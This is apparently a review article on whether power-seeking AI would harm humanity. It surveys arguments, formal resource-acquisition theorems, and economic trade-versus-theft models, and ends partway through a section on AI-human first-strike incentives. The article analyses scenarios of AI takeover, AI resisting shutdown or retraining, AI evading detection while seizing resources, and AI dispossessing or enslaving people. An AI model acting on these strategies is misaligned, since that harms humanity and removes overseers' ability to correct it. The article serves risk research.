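# Would power-seeking AI harm humanity, and how badly?

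## The question and its terms

Power-seeking AI usually means AI systems that work to gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, influence, force or freedom of action. Since the late 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that such systems could end humanity's control over its future or cause human extinction. Their case depends on two separate claims, that capable AI systems would seek power and that this would cause people catastrophic harm.

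Researchers have spent much less effort on the claim about harm. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it "comparatively neglected". Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condensed the argument to four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, their goals diverge from human goals, they seek power, and an existential catastrophe follows. She reviewed the evidence on divergent goals and power-seeking, found it "concerning but inconclusive", and did not cover the consequences. Power-seeking is misaligned when a system's objectives lead it to act against its developers' intentions. Hadshar knew of no public example of this, but some have appeared since.

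The reason to expect power-seeking is simple enough. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power, energy, matter or land, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to obtain them whatever its goal happens to be. Resource acquisition is the form of power-seeking that consists in obtaining such things. A toy version turned up when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The company rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the boxes and ramps lying around, as Carlsmith (2021) recounts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

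A system could find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that although money would help him with many of his goals, he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A catastrophe requires systems that would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would do so. His doubt is about how AI systems would behave, which leaves open what would happen to people if some of them did seek power on a large scale.

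### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and both Thorstad and Hadshar take its argument as a reference point. It has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, business and military strategy, persuasion), that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what power over people would gain them.
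2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
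6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's fourth premise introduces severity, with a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and that of Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and he cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. The world has therefore already come through a disaster of the size the threshold requires. By that estimate, the United States suffered sixteen times as much damage from Covid-19, and its people still ran their own affairs.

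The gap between this and the fifth premise is very large, and Carlsmith thought it somewhat less likely than not that the harm would grow that much, even granting everything earlier in the argument. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps wide bans on some kinds of system, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he also points to climate change, which governments have still not solved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. He adds that AI poses a difficulty of its own, because more capable systems would be better at predicting which grabs for power people will detect, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying fault remained.

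Power-seeking could make an AI failure harder to contain, because a capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, and its reach could grow beyond what its developers first gave it. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers meant it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does nothing to hold on to its position, so the engineers can take it off the grid once they notice. Fallout from a reactor is hard to clean up, but it has no strategy for spreading. The threat also doesn't require a single dominant AI system. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the world.

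The fifth premise also assumes that people lose power when AI systems gain it. Bales argues that this depends on what "lose" means. In what he calls domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. (Power over others can be legitimate. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the team with its consent and for its benefit.) In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, one that is good by their own standards, because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that AI power could lead to each of these, but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

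The sixth premise depends partly on definitions and partly on values. Someone who expects AI systems to build a good future of their own can accept that humanity would permanently lose power but deny, on moral grounds, that this would be a catastrophe.

### From costly to catastrophic

The mildest outcome is costly harm, meaning serious damage from which humanity can recover while keeping control of its future. AI systems might steal large sums, seize part of a country's infrastructure and manipulate the public for months before engineers and governments shut them down. The losses could be several times Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold and still count as costly harm.

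Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people survive and live well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live well on dividends, government payments or a basic income while the economy booms, but almost all economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands or has any use for. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormously wealthy. They cannot afford land and energy, though entertainment in virtual worlds may be nearly free. At the extreme, they fall below subsistence level, the resources a person or population needs to maintain itself. Kulveit and colleagues assume no coordinated grab for power in either scenario,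 only that AI replaces people in one function after another.

Irreversible collapse is the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable human civilisation. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example that doesn't involve AI, in which a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a collapse as reversible if the survivors can regain enough organisation and technology for a viable future, even if that takes centuries. Recovery would not require restoring today's states and industries.

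Extinction means that no living human remains. An event that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. Strictly, neither would an event that left a few survivors unable to have children, although extinction would follow unless they found a remedy. People live in many places and very different conditions, some with little dependence on modern infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would reach them all.

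An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves explains why the term has to cover more than extinction. A totalitarian regime that ruled the whole world forever, and kept most people in misery, might be about as bad as early extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the concern is with dying out early. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else with equally good lives, its disappearance as a biological category would not obviously be a loss. Philosophers also disagree about how to define the loss. Some would count only the value that the future actually loses. Under that definition, an observer writing just after a takeover (the seizure of effectively all power on Earth by misaligned AI systems) could not be certain that a catastrophe had occurred, because the new order might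 yet fall. Others would count the value that the future could be expected to lose, given the evidence at the time.

### Why the outcomes come apart

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend tracking three things separately in these outcomes: whether humans survive, whether they keep the capacity for civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over its course. The number of deaths doesn't capture all of these differences. For example, a large, healthy and prosperous population can have lost all influence permanently. A disaster that kills a large part of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but it may leave the survivors with the knowledge and institutions to recover and shape their future.

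Bales points to links in both directions between disempowerment and extinction. Disempowerment removes a safeguard against extinction, because people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions that affect it. Extinction would also leave humanity with no influence.

Sienicki and Sienicki also write down how the probabilities combine. Let Q be the chance that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, given that an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation has happened. Then:

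P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without any disaster)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a disaster is 10% and that Q is 90%. The disaster route then contributes one percentage point. The last term covers futures in which people gradually hand over decisions and eventually find that they cannot take them back, without a sudden collapse. An analyst who studies only disasters implicitly sets that term to zero.

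Both terms depend on permanence, and evidence that a harm is severe does not show that it will last. A society that has not recovered after fifty years may recover after two hundred. To call a loss permanent, one has to show why no realistic way of reversing it would ever become available. With power-seeking AI, one possible reason is that the systems themselves might keep preventing recovery.

### Channels of harm

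AI could harm people in five ways. The most familiar is force, where AI systems use weapons, engineered diseases or the threat of them to kill people or make them obey. The second is expropriation, where they take money, computers, factories or land by hacking, fraud or seizure. Third, AI systems could price people out by lawfully buying so much land, energy and raw materials that ordinary buyers can no longer afford what they need to live. Fourth, industrial expansion (very fast growth of AI-run factories, energy supply and computing) could destroy the human habitat by using up or spoiling the food, water, air and climate on which people depend. Fifth, people could lose political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service, and that a state funded by AI profits would have little incentive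 to keep representing them.

A system could do any of this out of indifference, without hostility. If it had no preference about what happens to humans, it could still outbid people for land or heat the planet past what they can bear. It could even kill people without hating them. Carlsmith notes that harming people might be useful to a system simply because they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources.

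The same channel could do very different amounts of harm. Theft by AI systems might cost a few banks a few billion dollars, or it might take most of the world's productive property out of human control. The amount of harm would depend on the systems' goals, how much more powerful than people they are, how much they would give up by leaving people alone, and whether anyone can still stop them.

No one has observed an AI takeover, so all the evidence on these points is indirect. Mathematical models of agents that gather resources give exact results only for agents that fit their assumptions, and real systems may not. Economists can work out when a stronger party does better by trading than by stealing, or what happens to human incomes in a lawful market full of AI competitors, but the answers depend on the assumed losses from conflict and the assumed ownership of capital. Physical estimates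 can show how much an AI system would give up by sparing humanity, but not whether it would accept that loss. Feasibility studies cover whether anything could kill every last person, not whether an AI system would try. History includes many cases of stronger groups and species having power over weaker ones, though the stronger side has never been a machine. Experiments and incidents have involved machines, but so far people have been able to switch them off. Philosophers can say which losses would be catastrophic and why, but not how likely they are. Experts asked for a probability have to weigh all of this with no past takeovers against which to check their judgement.

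## Mathematical models of an agent that gathers resources

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tested this idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* with a model of an agent that can draw on any part of the universe, including the part where people live. They say the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already expects AI systems to gather resources. The theorems are useful because they state the conditions exactly, which informal versions of the argument tend not to do.

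### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In the model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so the term covers machines and know-how as well as energy and matter.

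The agent ranks outcomes by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Here the number is a sum with one term for each of the n regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent finally stops. Nothing before that final state counts. The agent gives no weight to what happened along the way or to how it came by its resources, so a rule such as "don't steal" has no place in its preferences. Out of all the strategies open to it, it picks one with the highest U, and it never misjudges where a strategy will lead.

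Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the agent indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever state the region is in. They call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if every action in it returns at least the resources it uses, and at least one action yields something new. They have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. The formal definition is stricter, because no single step may use more resources than it returns.

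**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves free. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from region i. The agent may not gain anything by taking them, so leaving the region alone could be just as good.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i, and let V be the utility it can get from them with the proceeds of a cheap lunch in region i. If the agent is indifferent to region i and V > u, every optimal strategy takes resources from region i.

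**Theorem 3.** Now suppose the agent does care about region i, and let Δuᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state the region could be in. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from region i if

V − u > Δuᵢ

So an agent's concern for a region doesn't protect it if the agent could gain more by using the region's resources elsewhere than it would lose if the region went from its best state to its worst.

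Theorem 3 establishes only that the agent takes something, not how much harm it would do. An AI system that put up solar panels in an empty desert and touched nothing else on Earth would satisfy the theorem. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent that cares too much about a region to ruin it might still take a little. Determining how much an agent would take requires a concrete case, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide a toy one called the Bit Universe.

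### A small Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much the agent cares about each region.

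In a simple example, the universe has two regions of four bits each. Region a holds four 0s, and the agent gives it a weight of 1. People live in region h, which holds four 1s and has a weight of w. The agent starts with no energy. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to turn all of a into 1s, and it ends with a utility of 4. If it spares h, it has to burn two of a's bits to turn the other two into 1s, and it ends with a utility of 2 from a plus 4w from h. Burning part of h never beats the better of these two plans, so the agent spares h only if w is more than 1/2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with V = 4, u = 2 and Δuₕ = 4w.

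An agent that cares about region h with a weight of 0.4 still destroys it, because the agent has a slightly better use for the energy.

If we now add a region of four spare bits to which the agent gives no weight, the agent can burn those, turn all of a into 1s and leave h alone, for a utility of 4 + 4w. Burning h as well would gain it nothing, because a has no 0s left to change. The agent therefore spares h for any w above zero, however small. At w = 0, fuel from h and fuel from the spare region are equally good to the agent, so h may or may not survive.

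This is a small version of Tipler's argument, and it works only because the agent has nothing left to improve. If the agent had a second region like region a, with four more 0s and a weight of 1, the old threshold would apply again.

| Regions besides h | Utility if the agent burns h | Utility if it spares h | It spares h if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 + 4w | w > 1/2 |
| a and four spare bits | 4 | 4 + 4w | w > 0 |
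| a, a second region like a, and four spare bits | 8 | 6 + 4w | w > 1/2 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue against Tipler that an agent can mine both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Plentiful energy elsewhere is no reason to leave people alone unless taking their energy would use more than it yields. But the proof that an indifferent agent burns nearly all of the human region assumes that the agent cares about every other region and that those regions contain enough 0s to make use of the extra energy. Abundance protects people from an agent whose wants it can satisfy, but not from one that always has a use for more, unless that agent values them more than it values their resources. How much an AI system would give up by sparing the Earth is a question for physics.

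People would be as safe with an agent that wants little as with one that has abundant resources. If the agent were content with two 1s in region a, it could get them without touching h, even in the universe with only two regions. Any w above zero would again be enough to protect people.

A high weight can still go badly for the people in region h, because the agent values the number of 1s there rather than what the people want. Suppose they like to keep their bits in the pattern 0110. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that for any w above zero, the agent leaves at most one 0 in the region, since it can always burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. An agent that cares a great deal about h would therefore overwrite the pattern, and could do so more thoroughly if it had more energy.

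### When one side's gain is another's loss

The people in region h never do anything. To study a contest between AI systems and people, one needs a measure of power that depends on how everyone else behaves. The AI researcher Alex Turner had already defined power for a single agent: take a range of goals the agent might have, work out the best result it could get for each, and average over them. In 2021 Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended this to several players under Turner's mentorship. A player's power is now the best result it could expect while everyone else sticks to their present strategies, again averaged over its possible goals:

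POWERᵢ = average over i's goals of [the highest expected reward i could get, given the others' strategies]

Stavrianos applied this to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, so that whatever one side gains the others lose. He proved that in such games

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c

and that the total equals c exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

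Chess shows how the total can be larger than c. Score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and count a draw as a win for Black, so that c is 0. Two beginners make mistakes that a good player could exploit, so each has the power to win, and their powers add up to 2. As they improve, the mistakes disappear, and between perfect players the total falls to 0. Stavrianos explains that improving doesn't raise a player's own power, which already measures the best the player could do, but it reduces the opponents' power because they can no longer exploit the player's errors. If AI systems and people were in a contest like this, people would lose power as the systems became more competent, even if the systems gained no new resources.

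But players in a constant-sum game are completely opposed, not merely indifferent to each other. In the Bit Universe with spare bits, the agent can have everything it values while region h stays intact. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards could all have as much power as possible at once. The follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games and games with identical rewards as the two extremes of a more general relationship. Stavrianos's text on Turner's website now carries a warning from Turner, because it treats reward functions as if they specified a system's goals. Turner now considers this a misconception, since reward shapes how a system behaves in training without necessarily becoming its goal.

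Power doesn't have to be scarce, even among agents who are free to want different things. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would all accept any other topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open exactly when that happens.

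One recent experiment shows that an assistant can take power from someone without opposing them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user on a grid where boxes block the way, while a bystander pursues its own goals. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect which future state comes about. The bystander's empowerment played no part in the training. In 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

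Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which the assistant must disempower the bystander. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the total amount by which the assistant favours trade-offs more than the reference assistant does, and let ε be the most that its other actions can add to the bystander's empowerment. If ηδ > ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. Some actions could help both parties, so this is not a constant-sum game. A blocked corridor on a grid is a very mild harm, and the simulated bystander couldn't learn to work around the assistant as a person might. The rate of disempowerment also depended strongly on what the researchers trained the assistant to do, and more capable assistants did not always disempower the bystander more.

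### An agent with no opponents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out opponents almost entirely. The human region changes only when the agent acts on it, so people can't hide, strike back or switch the agent off. They acknowledge that the model handles other agents only if the agent can already predict their reactions. The three theorems also cover only resources that the agent can take without first using up others in a fight. Each theorem requires a "cheap lunch", and an invasion isn't one because it uses up weapons and energy before it yields anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force would, but they think it is reasonable to assume that trade does so only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

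The agent's perfect foresight is just as unrealistic. Real systems must rely on approximations, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model may have little bearing on which strategies a particular limited system would find. They reply that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region, a powerful enough approximate one very probably would too, if it could figure out how. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers more formal support, though for power-seeking in general rather than for stripping regions. He proves that many imperfect decision procedures also produce a tendency to seek power, if changing their settings can point them at different goals. He also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

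### How much power an agent would pursue

An agent that seeks power might stop well short of ruining anyone. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad's own hope to be paid every month, for example, is a pursuit of resources that threatens nobody.

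Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already examined Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model in these terms. He accepts the results for agents that don't care about people at all, but finds them unsurprising, comparing such agents to himself grinding coffee beans, which he cares little about. The harder case is an agent that cares to some extent. Theorem 3 makes it plausible that such an agent will sometimes move resources out of the human region, but most decision-makers responsible for more than one place sometimes do the same. For a catastrophe to occur, the agent must encounter an option that drains enough resources to disempower humanity permanently, and must judge taking it better than refraining. That judgment depends on the weights, which the theorems don't determine. In the Bit Universe, human designers presumably set them. Thorstad says the designers could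 easily make w large, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into the human region.

Thorstad is right about the mathematics. In the two-region example, h survives at a weight of 0.6 and perishes at 0.4, and the theorems give no reason to favour either weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that people would fare badly because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but as Thorstad points out, this is a separate claim that their theorems don't support. His claim that a large w would be simple to arrange is less convincing. Current AI systems have no setting for w, and the 0110 example shows that an agent can value a region highly and still override the people who live there.

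Thorstad also suggests ways to build an agent that would resist such trade-offs. Designers could cap its utility, make it risk-averse or prohibit some acts outright. They could also have it estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then either multiply the act's utility by that probability or rule the act out if the probability is too low. The theorems would not apply to an agent with a prohibition, because a prohibition concerns how the agent acts, and utility in the model depends only on outcomes. A cap helps to the extent that the agent gets close to it without the human region, as in the case where two 1s were enough.

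Defenders of the power-seeking argument can answer that an agent may not take on the values its designers intend. Thorstad doubts that the failure would be so complete. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner anticipates this kind of evidence, arguing that a system may well know what people want and still not do it unless its own objective matches human values. A model's answers in conversation are good evidence that it understands the moral point, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the means and something to gain.

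Another reply is that most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a class of simple decision problems. They showed that, among the ways of reshuffling the rewards an agent might assign to different states, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Being shut down closes off nearly every option, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals an agent is likely to have. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list of options, most reshufflings of his values would favour some crime, but he would be no likelier to commit one. Training may likewise make an agent much more likely to have some values than others.

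### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim about most goals. He describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible final outcomes. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money or energy might roughly do, the agent chooses that position with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

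In many choices, neither option is simply the more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. The boost would let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the others equally would choose the veto, which guarantees that it avoids that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the four would choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 under the veto. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals therefore couldn't predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

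It largely goes away if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer a different position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The argument from power-seeking is therefore most predictive for AI systems that have a good chance of overpowering everyone else. Tarsney thinks it may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many strong rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain it is dangerous.

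Such a large gap in power would also make the Bit Universe a better guide to reality, because people could no longer make it difficult or risky for the agent to take their resources. Even then, Tarsney allows that an agent might not seek power if its prospects without it were already very good or if seeking it had very serious downsides. He also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry, so the exact odds hardly matter for that decision. It is harder to calculate how likely such an agent would be to seek power when it had only a small chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. That calculation requires well-founded assumptions about the agent's goals, which he leaves to future research.

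## Economic models of whether a stronger AI would trade or steal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI system to trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force would. Economists have ways of working out how long that is, because they have often studied rulers and bandits who could have taken everything but took only part of it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this restraint with a bandit who stops roaming and settles down. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. A bandit passing through takes all 100, since he gains nothing from next year's harvest. If a bandit stays and takes everything, the villagers stop planting more than they can hide, and he gets perhaps 10 sacks a year from then on. If he takes only 40, they have a reason to keep planting, and he collects 40 every year. After ten years he has 400 sacks instead of 190. Olson called this stake in other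 people's productivity an "encompassing interest", and it gives the bandit a reason to hold back even if he doesn't care about the villagers.

### Skimming, taxing and paying in advance

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applied this reasoning to an AI system that is far more capable than humans and gives their welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing serves its goal better unless theft has some drawback for the AI. Thompson starts with a world in which people are well protected and then removes their protections one at a time.

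At first, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI expects punishment only if punishing it would hurt people less than putting up with the theft. If so, the AI buys the zinc. If the theft is small or punishing it would hurt people a lot, they tolerate it, much as societies tolerate some crime.

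Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the areas nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI can now steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything once, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it gets each year after people have fled. If a single theft makes people leave for good, the AI prefers to skim when

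T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience, meaning how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. The AI skims if the discounted future income it would lose by grabbing everything now is at least as large as what it would gain. With the village's numbers (S = 100, T = 40, s = 10), it skims if δ is at least 2/3.

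Thompson then removes the rivals from the model, leaving one dominant AI and people who have no moves left in the game. The same inequality determines the outcome, but T is now a yearly tax and s is the little that people produce after losing everything. A patient AI taxes them. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate if that led people to produce enough extra zinc.

Finally, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AI systems have shaky claims to the same zinc. It has no future income to protect. But people move first, and they can choose to produce only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, and Thompson assumes that robbing people at subsistence level is worth less to it than ignoring them. It can also pay in advance for zinc that people will make later. It does so if

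β ≥ I/E

where E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β measures its patience while it waits for delivery. If E is 60 and I is 45, it pays whenever β is at least 0.75. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they stay poor.

Thompson adapted this last game from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. The game ends as soon as people deliver the zinc, so the AI never has a chance to take back its payment. A real AI system that stayed nearby could take it back, and people who expected that would have less reason to produce anything.

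### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes from these games that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no way out, and the AI is short-sighted.

Most takeover arguments are about a system stronger than any government, which people could not punish. They could punish a weaker system if they noticed what it had done. In the model, people always see the AI's choice, but in practice, as Carlsmith warns, a more capable system would be better at avoiding detection.

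Threatening to leave protects people only if at least one rival of similar strength takes less from them and doesn't collude with the first AI. The AI must also want something people can take with them, such as their labor and skills. Mines, farmland and rivers can't be moved, so threatening to leave gives people no leverage over an AI that mainly wants the land.

Thompson thinks a powerful AI would probably be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. But this gives it a reason for patience only if it expects to keep its position. AI companies regularly replace their models, and a system that expects its developer to replace it in a few months may have little to lose by taking what it can. Thompson also warns about proposals to give AI systems short-term preferences to make them less likely to seek power or resist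 shutdown. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything for later.

The result also depends on a fourth condition, that T is larger than s. This means that people who work and pay tax are worth more to the AI each year than whatever it could get after ruining them. In a footnote, Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. The AI might be better than people at making zinc and still prefer to use its computing power to design nanomachines.

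But an AI that has removed people from their land can put machines there instead. Suppose robots could grow 50 sacks a year for the AI on the villagers' fields. Then s is 50, more than the 40 the AI would collect in tax, and the inequality would require δ to be at least 1.2, which is impossible because δ is always below 1. Patience now makes things worse for the villagers, because a patient AI puts more weight on the larger future harvests. At δ = 0.9, taxing them is worth 400 sacks to the AI and getting rid of them is worth 550.

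The most important question is whether the AI would keep needing human output. AI systems currently depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and repair power lines, so a system that took over tomorrow would need those people to keep working. That need would end once machines could do the same jobs more cheaply, and a patient AI could wait for that. Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that if its pollution harmed people, they could pay it to stop. However, an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want people's land and energy, and people who have nothing else it wants can't pay it.

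People can be very badly off in this model even without the worst outcome. Thompson includes slavery as a case of encompassing interest, in which a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if that raised their output. Humanity would survive but remain disempowered for as long as the AI ruled.

### When power itself costs resources

Thompson takes the AI's strength as given. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, works out when gaining that strength would be worthwhile for the AI. He starts with a "jungle economy", a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which the strong can take everything from the weak. Gans ranks humans by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI that wants to make paperclips. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

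But the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and lets the AI take the property of everyone weaker than y. It chooses y to make the following as large as possible:

(the property of everyone weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI ends up with everything if robbing the next strongest person always brings in more than the extra strength costs. Suppose people hold equal amounts that add up to 1, and becoming strong enough to rob the weakest fraction y of them costs ky²/2, where a larger k makes strength more expensive. At k = 0.5, each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI robs everyone, spending a quarter of what it takes. At k = 2, it stops at y = 1/2, because robbing anyone in the stronger half would cost more than it brought in.

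The AI must also carry out each step using resources it has already taken. Gans points out that the first step must therefore require no resources, and says philosophers usually imagine the AI starting by persuading people or trading services with them. So good protection for the easiest targets could stop an AI from ever starting, even if taking everything would have left it better off in the end. The model may also understate people's strength, since it doesn't allow them to join forces.

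Gans mainly argues that a clever AI might choose not to become powerful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the AI that created it and would want resources for its own purposes. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with the specialist that humans have with AI. It would foresee losing everything and leave the specialist switched off. It would still create research AIs, since they couldn't take anything from it, and it would trade for its zinc. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would leave people no worse off.

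He considers whether the paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over what it seized and then stop. He thinks this would fail, because the specialist could never be sure its work was finished and would keep accumulating power in case it was needed. He also acknowledges that the argument no longer works if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. In that case, the AI takes everything whenever the costs allow.

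An AI might be able to make itself stronger without creating a new kind of system, by buying weapons or political influence or by running more copies of itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. An AI with loyal copies would risk much less by making itself stronger.

### Why each side would strike first

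In Thompson's model, people act against the AI only after it has stolen from them. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, let either side strike first. Their game is about moderately powerful AI systems, which people can't reliably control but which would still run a risk by fighting humans.

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system spends time on its own goals, the company loses money, so the company has a reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so the system has a reason to resist. It could also target anyone who might help the company, even though the company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown.

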